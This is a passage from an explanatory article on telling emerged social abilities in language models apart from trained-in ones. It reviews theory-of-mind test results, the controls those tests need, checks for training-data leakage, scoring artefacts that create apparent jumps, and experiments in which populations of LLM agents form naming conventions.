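# Did a Social Ability in a Learning System Emerge, or Was It Trained In? How to Test the Claim

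## What "emerged" and "trained in" mean

Learning systems such as language models sometimes show social abilities, such as tracking what a character in a story believes, replying warmly to an upset user, or settling on a common name for something after exchanges with other models. Developers train in some of these abilities deliberately, by rewarding them or supplying examples to copy. Others appear without anyone aiming for them, and researchers often say that these "emerged". The two kinds can look the same from the outside, so telling them apart takes evidence about how the system came to behave as it does. A high test score is only a small part of that evidence.

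In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested whether 41 language models with public weights (the numbers that training adjusts) respond to what a character knows. In a typical passage, John puts a book in a box and goes out, and someone else moves the book to a basket while he is away. The passage breaks off at a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the experimenters compare the probabilities that the model gives to "box" and "basket". In half of the 192 passages, the character stays and watches the move. For 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably according to what the character had seen. The best models favoured the right place in 74.5% of passages, compared with 82.7% for people and 56.4% for the average model. The sample left out the large commercial models, which may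 well do better. One of the top scorers had been trained only to predict text, and nobody had rewarded it for keeping track of what John knows, which raises the question of where its right answers came from.

### How training works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to raise the probability it gives, at each position, to the token that actually came next. This lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training objective, meaning the quantity that training raises or lowers, is the average loss over the text, and its formula doesn't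 refer to beliefs or people.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a better one, in steps that *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate good responses to a selected set of requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward can come from human raters who mark the replies they prefer or, for agents in simulated worlds, from points in a game. Unlike an example to imitate, which shows the behaviour itself, a reward specifies only the result, so the system has to find some way of getting it.

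Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so researchers can give the same test to the model at many stages. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) did this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They found that models began to answer questions about stories like John's better than chance fairly late in pretraining, and that only larger models trained on a great deal of text did so.

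A prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it, and a system prompt is a standing instruction that an operator places before the conversation. Both can change the model's behaviour a lot without changing its weights.

### Relational capacities

A relational capacity is an ability to represent, respond to, learn from or coordinate with another agent. Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and to predict behaviour from them, is the one at issue in John's story. Social learning is another: an agent in a simulated maze finds the exit sooner because it follows one that knows the way. Groups of models can arrive at shared conventions, and a chatbot can be warm toward its user. ("Relational" also has a use in psychology for reasoning about abstract relations such as "same" and "different", which is a separate topic.)

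Some of these abilities are much more likely than others to have been trained in deliberately. Developers want warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) point out in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and that companion services design theirs for friendship, so we should assume by default that a warm chatbot was deliberately made that way. It is harder to name anyone who wanted a base model to keep track of John's beliefs.

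### Three meanings of "emergent"

People who argue about emergence in AI often mean different things by the word. Sometimes they mean that an ability was not a target of training, which is a claim about its origin. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found this use in studies of numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning. They also observe that people rarely call an engineered system emergent, because its designers intended its behaviour. The opposite of "emerged" in this sense is "trained in", which covers any ability that the objective, the reward, chosen examples or the prompt specified. The word "emerged" on its own is best kept for abilities that were not targets of training.

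Since 2022, much of the literature has used "emerged" to mean that an ability appeared abruptly as models got larger. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give three-digit addition as an example. Accuracy was 1% in a model with 6 billion parameters (weights), 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

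Critics objected that all-or-nothing scoring creates such jumps, and that they fade when near misses earn partial credit. Berti and colleagues are not persuaded, because the partial-credit measure in question can count a sum that is wrong by 7,000 as a one-token error, and some tasks show jumps even under smooth measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests why both sides can produce convincing graphs. Copies of the same small model, trained from different random starting points, split into a successful and an unsuccessful cluster at many sizes. A curve drawn through one run per size can therefore show a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on chance.

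The shape of the curve does not show where an ability came from. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes abilities as appearing suddenly whether or not developers trained for them explicitly. An untargeted ability can also grow slowly. In Trott and colleagues' sample, accuracy on the belief stories rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

An older meaning comes from the study of complex systems, where an emergent property belongs to a whole but not to its parts. For example, no single molecule in a fluid has a pressure, but the fluid does, and an engineer can predict its flow without following the molecules. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word for something close to this, and propose conditions for applying it. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, reply in effect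 that a loose version fits most deep networks, including a simple one that sorts texts by sentiment. For a single model, then, this meaning does little to distinguish a surprising ability from an ordinary one. It is more useful for groups, since no member of a population can have a convention alone.

### Where an ability can come from

A relational capacity that shows up in a test has at least six possible origins.

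- Training may reward it directly, as when human raters prefer sympathetic replies and reinforcement learning makes the model more sympathetic.
- The model may imitate chosen examples. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the model replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, trained five models on them, and got five warmer models.
- It may be a by-product, meaning something that was not a target but helped the system meet its objective. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found components that track a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. The same components respond to out-of-date photographs, where no one's beliefs are involved.
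- The prompt may produce it. Ibrahim and colleagues also made two models warmer with a system prompt alone.
- It may arise only in interaction. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model meet in random pairs, each choosing one of ten letters and scoring when the two choices matched. The prompt never mentioned a wider group, yet the whole population settled on one letter.
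- The test may create the appearance of an ability. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, reran the 192 passages on the base model that had done so well for Trott and colleagues. When the last sentence contained "thinks", it got 94% of the false-belief passages right, but only 19% of those in which the character had watched the move. The verb seems to do much of the work.

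An ability counts as trained in if it comes from reward, chosen examples or the prompt. It counts as emerged if it is a by-product of training or arises only in interaction. An apparent ability that is only an artefact of the test is neither, since there is no ability to explain.

Social abilities are often partly trained in and partly emergent. In the letter game, the prompt specified points for matching a partner, and only the agreement of the whole group went beyond what it specified. Post-training makes the two harder to separate. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compare it to the cooperative pressure on human speakers, because it rewards helpful replies and penalises failures to coordinate with what the user intended. That pressure indirectly rewards a model for working out what other people have in mind, so a good false-belief score from a post-trained chatbot is weaker evidence of emergence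 than the same score from a base model.

By-products probably cause the most confusion, because a simple objective can produce complex abilities. Keller and Eisenmann call the opposite assumption a misconception and compare the case with evolution, where the pressure to survive and reproduce led to territorial defence and social bonds. Text prediction could lead to belief-tracking in a similar way. Characters in stories act on what they know, so a model that registers that John left before the book moved will, on average, predict the next word better than one that does not, and training keeps whatever lowers the loss. This argument shows only that belief-tracking could be a by-product. Predicting the object's old location whenever "thinks" appears would also lower the loss on many stories, and the objective alone does not show which of the two a model has learned.

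### What "never explicitly trained" leaves open

Claims of emergence often rest on the statement that nobody explicitly trained the model for the ability. Rogers and Luccioni noted that this could mean either that the model saw no training data for the ability, or that it did and the developers were unaware of it. Under the second reading, whether an ability is emergent depends on what the developers knew. The first is very hard to establish, because someone would have to show that nothing in the training text could have supplied the answer. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no ability that met this standard. They added that a newly written test is not enough to meet it, since the test may closely resemble something the model has read.

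The strict reading looks hopeless for theory of mind. A language model is trained on millions of human stories about minds, including detective novels, farces, and forum posts about who knew what about whom, and on psychology textbooks that describe the false-belief task and give the answer. This material can teach the model something about theory of mind even if nobody chose it for that purpose. The distance between the training text and what the model can do varies. Repeating the answer to a published test is recall. Handling a new story with the same structure requires more, and following beliefs through situations quite unlike the training text requires more still. It seems fair to speak of an emerged ability only toward the far end of that range.

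Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2, that base model's family, and established that it contained none of the 192 passages, so the model could not have recalled the exact items. But they note that the passages are very similar in format to the Sally-Anne test, the best-known version of the task, which uses two dolls.

### The false-belief task

The format goes back to 1983, when the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi. Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The children then had to say where Maxi would look for it when he came home. A child who reports only where the chocolate is will point to the green cupboard. To point to the blue one, a child apparently has to separate what Maxi believes from what is true.

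None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, while 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. The original abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, also describes two controls. Forgetting explained few of the mistakes, since four- to six-year-olds who answered incorrectly had forgotten the first location in only about 20% of cases. And when children answered correctly, 85% of the time they also predicted that the character would send a rival to the wrong place and a friend to where he believed the object was. That is better evidence than a single right answer, because the same belief has to explain two different actions.

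Psychologists still dispute what the task measures. *False-belief understanding in infants* (Baillargeon, Scott and He, 2010) reviews experiments that ask the child no direct question, and argues that infants in their second year can already attribute false beliefs. Other work suggests that the classic version is too easy to pass. Medical Xpress (2021) reported experiments that added a third box, which never held the chocolate. Young children split evenly between the two empty boxes, as if they knew only that Maxi would not go to the full one, which is enough to give the right answer every time when there are just two boxes.

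If children can pass such tasks without grasping the belief, so can a model. Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) recounts the controversial choice that followed: either theory of mind had spontaneously emerged in language models, or the classic tasks do not measure it. A third possibility is that the tasks could measure a real ability that post-training had put there.

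### The order of the checks

There is little use in tracing the source of an ability that the test itself produced, so some checks have to come before others. A sensible order is:

1. Check that the ability is real, by altering the test and seeing whether the answers change as they should.
2. Rule out recall by looking for data leakage, the presence in the training data of the test, its answers or descriptions of the expected result.
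3. Follow the ability through checkpoints and post-training to see when it appears.
4. Remove the suspected source from the training text and train again, a procedure known as ablation.
5. Train agents that have read nothing, so that human stories cannot be the source.
6. Train the ability on purpose in a comparable system, and compare the results.
7. Look inside the network for the mechanism behind the behaviour.
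8. Where several models interact, test whether the ability belongs to the group or to its members.
9. Where a user reports that a bond formed in conversation, look at the post-training, the prompt and the user's own contribution before crediting emergence.
10. Weigh the results together and grade the claim.

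## Checking that the ability is real and not a product of the test

Before asking whether an ability emerged, researchers need to check that it exists. A high score does not prove this, because a model may reach the right answers in a simpler way, such as by repeating the words on a label or by always answering that a story's character is mistaken. A good test includes items on which these shortcuts fail. Early tests of theory of mind in language models had few such items, and the results changed a great deal once researchers added them.

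### Kosinski's results before and after the controls

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of language models and suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of their improving language skills. In the March 2023 preprint, davinci-003, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, solved 90% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 95%. In the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2024, davinci-003 solved 20% and GPT-4 solved 75%. An older model, davinci-002, fell from 70% to 5%.

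Half the tasks resemble the story of John's book, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. The other half use a mislabelled container. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes a sentence in which Sam phones a friend to say what the bag is full of, and the right answer is "chocolate".

In the early stories the character always had a false belief, so a model could pass by repeating the label or naming the place the object had been moved from. For the final version, Kosinski wrote three true-belief controls for each task, each removing one cause of the false belief. In the story about a labeled bag, Sam looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell Sam what the bag contains. In the stories about moved objects, the owner watches the move, hears about it, or the object ends up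 back where it started. A model that always repeats the label will be wrong when Sam has looked inside or spoken to the cousin, and a model that always predicts a false belief will fail all three controls.

Every story also has a reversed version, in which popcorn and chocolate, or the two hiding places, are swapped. This catches a model that tends to write "chocolate" after "a bag full of" regardless of the story. Each story comes with two prompts, one about what is really in the bag and one about what Sam believes, to check that the model has followed the plot. A model gets credit for a task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly, two for each of the eight stories. Studies of children usually score less strictly, so the comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds is rough and probably a little unfair to GPT-4.

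Davinci-003's score fell 70 points in two stages. Rewriting the stories and prompts lowered it from 90% to 60%, and adding the true-belief controls lowered it from 60% to 20%. (The early tasks already had reversed versions.) The second drop could mean that the model had passed two-thirds of the remaining tasks by a shortcut, but it could also be the result of scattered errors. The controls raised the number of stories per task from two to eight, and a model that makes scattered errors is less likely to get all eight stories right than to get two right. If the errors were independent, a score of 60% on two stories would become 0.6⁴, or about 13%, on eight, which is lower than the 20% that Kosinski found. Separate scores for each kind of story are therefore needed to tell whether davinci-003 was using a shortcut or was just unreliable.

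Kosinski's more persuasive evidence comes from giving GPT-4 the stories one sentence at a time. In one story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves it to a box. Once John had put the cat in the basket, GPT-4 gave a probability of about 100% that he would look for it there. At the sentence where Mark moves the cat, that probability stayed the same, but GPT-4's prediction of which container the cat would jump out of switched to the box. A preference for one word could not produce both patterns.

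*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still reports that davinci-003 scored 93% on false-belief tasks and performed at the level of a nine-year-old. Kosinski reported results like this before adding the controls.

### Small changes to the stories

Weeks after the first preprint, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed two of Kosinski's stories so that the character should no longer be mistaken, or so that the question was about someone who knew the truth. Davinci-003 still mostly predicted a false belief. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer after prompts with a belief verb ("She believes that the bag is full of", "John thinks that the cat is in the") and without one ("She loves eating", "John will look for the cat in the").

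| Change to the story | Wrong answer, with belief verb | Wrong answer, without |
|---|---|---|
| The popcorn bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 74% |
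| Mark has told John that he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The error in the last row is hard to dismiss because the story hardly changes. Mark put the cat in the box himself, but the model still predicted that he would think it was in the basket. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* reports a similar error in a newer model, OLMo 2 13B. Its answers about the person who moved the object depended on what the other character knew.

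For the first row, Ullman originally reported that the model also got the transparent bag wrong without the belief verb, but later traced this to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag". The model favoured popcorn with one space and chocolate with two. Because the answer depended on a stray space, it is poor evidence for or against the ability.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gives the right answer to a hundred small multiplications and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small ones, and nobody would say that it is 99% able to multiply. Kosinski replied in the later version of the study that Ullman had picked two tasks out of 40, and that a failure can have other causes. Deprived children once failed an intelligence-test question because they did not know what a regatta was, and davinci-003 might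 likewise have failed because it could not correctly interpret the word "transparent".

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested that kind of explanation by rewriting the transparent-container story in small steps, each adding a piece of reasoning the model might be missing. They concluded that models often fail because they do not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This partly supports Kosinski, but it is a weak defence, because knowing that people learn things by seeing them is a large part of theory of mind. It also does not explain the failures in the stories about the trusted friend and Sam's own label.

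The complaint about picking two tasks was fair, and Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) addressed it in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* by altering the whole set. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.) They wrote true-belief versions of Kosinski's mislabelled containers and up to four Ullman-style alterations of every story, for 183 questions in total. Models scored lower on the altered items. The researchers also ran 15 models on other social tests and compared each with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. One model got 96% on a set of questions about the social behaviour of moving shapes, but no model beat the baseline on a test of faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Question format also affected scores. On one set of everyday social situations, GPT-4 scored 79% when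 it picked from a list of options and 72% when it reasoned step by step first. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models of the time had some ability, mixed with a lot of guessing from surface patterns.

A flawed test can also hide an ability, so failures need controls as much as successes do. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared the GPT and LLaMA2 families with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs and indirect requests but did badly on faux pas, where LLaMA2 did better than people. Follow-up versions of the stories showed that both faux pas results were misleading. LLaMA2 seems to have had a general tendency to answer that the speaker did not know, which is correct whenever the remark is a faux pas. GPT-4 could make the inference but tended not to commit to an answer.

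### A battery that balances the shortcuts

Trott and colleagues used 192 passages, made up of 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, designed to make several shortcuts useless at once. The versions combine four two-way choices: whether the character sees the move, whether the last sentence uses a verb such as "thinks" or describes a search ("looks for"), which location the passage mentions first, and which it mentions last. Each location appears exactly twice. A model that always names the original location would score 100% on a test made up only of false-belief stories, but it scores 50% on this one, as does a model that always names the location mentioned last.

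For each passage, the experimenters calculated the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the original and new locations. They then tested whether a statistical model of the log odds became reliably worse when it left out what the character had seen. The 14 models that counted as sensitive to the character's knowledge passed this test, which is a weaker requirement than answering correctly. A model that gives "box" a probability of 90% when John is away and 70% when he watches is responding to what John knows, but still picks the box both times. This helps explain how a third of the models could be sensitive to the character's knowledge when average accuracy was not far above chance.

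Trott and colleagues also compared the models with 613 people, who had each completed one passage. What the character had seen affected people far more than it affected any model. For all 41 models, the character's knowledge still predicted people's answers after the researchers accounted for the model's log odds. However, both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. This is probably because of a convention of language that a model can learn from text, in which "John thinks the book is in the box" hints that the book may be somewhere else.

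The verb effect appears throughout the earlier results. In all eight rows of Ullman's table, the wrong answer is more likely with the belief verb than without it. Kosinski's early prompts used "believes" and "thinks", and the final ones do not, which may account for part of the fall from 90% to 60%. A test with only false-belief stories and only the word "thinks" will therefore inflate the score of almost any competent language model. This bias doesn't show that a model has no theory of mind, since people share it.

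### How scoring can make a jump

The strict scoring that makes Kosinski's final version more convincing also makes progress look more sudden. Suppose a model gets each of the eight stories in a task right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. It then gets all eight right, and so solves the task, with probability *p*⁸. The task score rises from 20% to 75% when *p* rises from about 82% to about 96%.

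| Model | Tasks solved | Stories right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 (January 2022) | 5% | 69% |
| davinci-003 (November 2022) | 20% | 82% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 75% | 96% |

The models improved in two nearly equal steps when measured in stories, but by 15 points and then 55 when measured in whole tasks, which looks like a breakthrough. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) describes the general effect, in which steady improvement in *x* looks like a leap when the score behaves like *x*ⁿ and there are only a few models to plot.

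The assumption of independence is probably too generous, because errors may well cluster in the harder tasks. If they do, the figures for single stories are lower and more of the jump is real. Strict scoring is still the right choice for deciding whether a model can do something dependably, but it is a poor measure of how fast the ability arrived.

The same arithmetic is central to the wider dispute over the abilities that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* called emergent. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues blamed all-or-nothing scoring and argued that many of the jumps were a mirage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they showed that the probability a model gives to each correct token rises smoothly and predictably with the model's size. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer's team also deliberately produced apparently emergent abilities in networks that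 process images.

The replies have partly succeeded. Berti and colleagues still see jumps on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that smooth measures can also mislead. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the right answer, so lower is better. Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options, each equally often correct. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, though neither has learned anything about how the questions relate to the answers. A smooth curve may therefore reflect this irrelevant kind of progress while the ability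 is still absent.

False-belief tests are open to the same mistake. As a model improves, it may give "basket" a higher probability just because it has learned that such sentences end with a container. A test should measure whether "basket" becomes more likely relative to "box" when the character has seen the move, as the log odds in Trott and colleagues' study do.

The reply, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also proposes a different definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. With this definition, the reply still found tipping points when using continuous measures. Some jumps are therefore real and others are products of scoring, and we cannot tell from Kosinski's results alone which kind they show.

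### Why a jump says little about origin

A real jump in scores does not by itself show what caused it. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter that PNAS published in response to Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argued that the sudden improvement in newer models made it likely that developers had explicitly trained or engineered them to solve theory-of-mind tasks. Kosinski had described the same scores as a gradual improvement and took this as a sign that the ability grew along with the models' command of language.

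Neither inference is safe. Whether the scores rise suddenly or gradually depends heavily on the scoring method, as the all-eight calculation shows. Even a real jump could occur whether the ability was trained in or emerged. A developer might have added false-belief stories to post-training between two releases, or the ability might be a by-product of several component skills, the last of which the model had just acquired. The models in Kosinski's series also differ in much more than size. Davinci-002 and davinci-003 have the same estimated number of parameters, 175 billion, so extra parameters do not explain the difference between 5% and 20%. Some change in training probably does, but it could be anything from adding examples of the task itself to improving general instruction-following.

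The same goes for the claim, also quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and the use of examples in the prompt. Testing this claim means varying those sources, because the steepness of a curve has no bearing on where an ability comes from.

Pang and colleagues suggested a better approach, which is to look for signs of explicit training. They argued that a model trained on false-belief stories would attribute false beliefs to characters in any story with a similar pattern, even one in which the container is transparent. They borrowed the idea from an experiment in which chimpanzees had to use their own experience of goggles to work out what a competitor could see. They also called for tests whose patterns differ radically from anything in the published literature, because changing only the names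 and objects is not enough.

The transparent-container test is good at showing whether a model has learned a template, but less good at showing who supplied it. Pretraining text contains many retellings of the Sally-Anne story, and a model could over-learn the pattern from them without any developer intending it. The letter partly acknowledges this, noting that human-written text might allow models to pass by pattern recognition. A more direct test would be to train a comparable model on such stories deliberately and see whether it makes the same errors. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply.

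### Where models stand in 2026

The classic stories no longer separate strong models from adults. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions about beliefs about other beliefs, such as what I think that you believe that she knows. GPT-4, by then an old model, matched adults overall and beat them on questions with six levels of nesting.

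The alterations are more revealing. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) studied them with a focus on reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer and are rewarded in post-training for answers that a computer can check. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini all got full marks on the ordinary Sally-Anne test. For the altered versions, the researchers wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, because the models might have read the originals. For example, they replaced the popcorn with a box of children's toys labelled "nike shoes".

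The newer models handled most of the changes that davinci-003 had failed on. Claude got full marks when the labelled container was transparent, when the character could not read, when a friend had revealed the contents and when the character had written the label. But when an object was moved between transparent containers, or lay on top of them in plain sight, Claude, R1 and Grok 3 mini scored zero. GPT-5 scored half marks for the transparent containers and zero for the objects on top. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes look trivial only to someone who can picture the scene. They may be right, but neither they nor Ullman reports how people answer these items, and each change was tested with only one story and two questions.

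Claude's reasoning can be switched off. Claude earned 10 of the 14 points on the altered stories with reasoning on, and 7 with it off. In one case, with reasoning off, it answered that Jake, who had just filled a box with toys and labelled it himself, believed the box held shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself. De Haan and colleagues take this to mean that the model already had the ability and that reasoning makes it use the ability more dependably. If so, this stage of post-training strengthened the ability but did not create it. However, switching off reasoning does not turn Claude back into its base model, so the comparison cannot show what the base model could do.

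The same paper reproduces benchmark results that show why true-belief controls are still necessary. On reworded versions of the Sally-Anne test, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% and 80.5%. Testing only false beliefs would exaggerate the gap between the models, whose averages across both question types are 68% and 59.5%. Much of the difference between them seems to come from which answer each gives by default.

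Questions about stories may also fail to show what a model can do when it has to act. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) asked models to lead other agents to particular beliefs through planned actions rather than conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants did, though changes of context affected it more than them. For some models, failing a question about a situation predicted failing to act well in it, but this was not true of GPT-5. A wrong answer to a question is therefore weak evidence that a strong model lacks the ability. Models newer than GPT-5 are now in use and may well pass the items it failed.

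The ability is real in at least the strongest models. They respond to what characters know across many changes of wording and plot, and some can use this in planning. Their remaining errors raise a suspicion about where the ability came from. In one of de Haan and colleagues' stories, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is away. In its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower was now in plain view on the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues doubt that recognising the test explains the models' success, since that would not help them with sarcasm or white lies, but here Claude recognised the test and gave the standard answer even though the question had changed.

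## Ruling out recall of the training data

When Claude treated the altered story about the flower as the standard test, it was probably recalling something it had read. A model can have met a test in its training text in at least four ways:

- It may have read the exact item, such as one of Kosinski's popcorn stories.
- It may have read a paraphrase with other names and objects. A search for matching strings of words will miss most of these.
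- It may have learned the general format. A newly written story about a moved object still has the plot of the Sally-Anne test.
- It may have read a published account of the expected result. An article reporting that groups who play a certain game end up agreeing gives away how the game should end.

Recall of published results is the hardest kind to rule out, because a model could reproduce a known finding even when the situation is worded in a completely new way. A dispute over the letter game that Ashery and colleagues ran centres on this possibility.

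### The naming game

The study, published in *Science Advances* in May 2025, used a version of the naming game. Researchers have simulated this game since the 1990s and have also run it with human volunteers, so a model's training data could include plenty of text about it.

Each time two of the 24 agents met, Ashery and colleagues showed each agent the ten letters in shuffled order, its score, and a record of its last five encounters. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Nothing rewarded agreement across the group, and the prompt described a game with a single partner. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed on one letter by about round 15, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

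Some letters won much more often than others. In a simpler version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, yet all 40 groups settled on M. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and found that it began in the agents' third encounter. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next with a probability of 0.848. An agent with the two letters swapped in its memory chose Q with a probability of only 0.451. These probabilities would be equal if the letters made no difference.

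This favours M. Suppose two agents with these mirrored memories have just met, and one played Q while the other played M. The expected number of them playing M in their next encounters is 0.848 + (1 − 0.451), or about 1.4, up from one, so M spreads over many such meetings.

The experimenters got these probabilities by giving a single model a memory and asking it to choose. The bias was therefore present in single agents, but it appeared only once their memory contained something.

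Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable a convention was. They started groups in full agreement, then had some agents always play the other letter. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest of the group.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
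| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents at all.

A further test used the base model of Llama 3.1, with two random strings in place of the letters. The model had almost no preference at first, but by the second encounter it chose one string with an average probability of 63%. Ashery and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning didn't cause the bias. That seems right, but the base model hardly played the game. After a match, it repeated one string 69% of the time and the other only 47%, while the fine-tuned model repeated its choice 99.4% of the time. The test covered the first three encounters and not the convergence of a whole group, so it gives no reason to think that base models would form conventions. Post-training may well have taught the model to repeat successful choices, or at least to do so reliably.

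### The objections and the reply

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. One concerns a rule in the simulation code. In the classic naming game, each agent keeps an inventory of names and deletes all but the matching one after a match. This makes another match on that name more likely, so Barrie and Törnberg consider the models' later choices trivial.

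Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is that the models may have recognised the game and reproduced descriptions of it from their training data. They showed the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move was to repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the observed behaviour would be the same whether the agents were forming a convention or using what they had already learned about how players behave in such games.

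The original team replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They said that the deletion rule is a standard part of the game and that the interesting question is how pairs who have settled on different names come to agree. Sticking to a successful name can even hinder this agreement. The rule also treats all names alike, so it can't explain why some names win more often than others.

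Later experiments answer this objection better than the reply did. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) used agents that remember only their last five encounters, with no deletion after a match. Nearly all the groups still converged. Deletion doesn't guarantee convergence either. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) fixed the deletion rule in code and let the model decide only whether to accept a word. With Microsoft's Phi-3 at the lowest randomness setting, 150 agents had not agreed after 175,000 steps.

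On leakage, Flint Ashery and colleagues made several points:

- Recognising a coordination game does not tell an agent which name to choose, because all the names are equally good.
- The models thought they had one partner. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether they faced a single player or a population, and every answer was a single player.
- Repeating a successful choice is a natural inference from the prompt. If agents did so rigidly, different pairs would lock in different names and the group would never agree.
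- Agents following a script would not give way to a committed minority, and Llama 3.1 groups would not drop an established name unprompted.
- The collective bias differs between models, which a shared literature would not explain.
- A model may recognise a game and still take the prompt literally. The reply concedes that this is difficult to test.

The answers about a single player are weaker evidence than the reply suggests. If what a model says about a game is poor evidence of how it plays, then these answers are poor support for the defence as well as for the criticism.

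### What a reciting model would do

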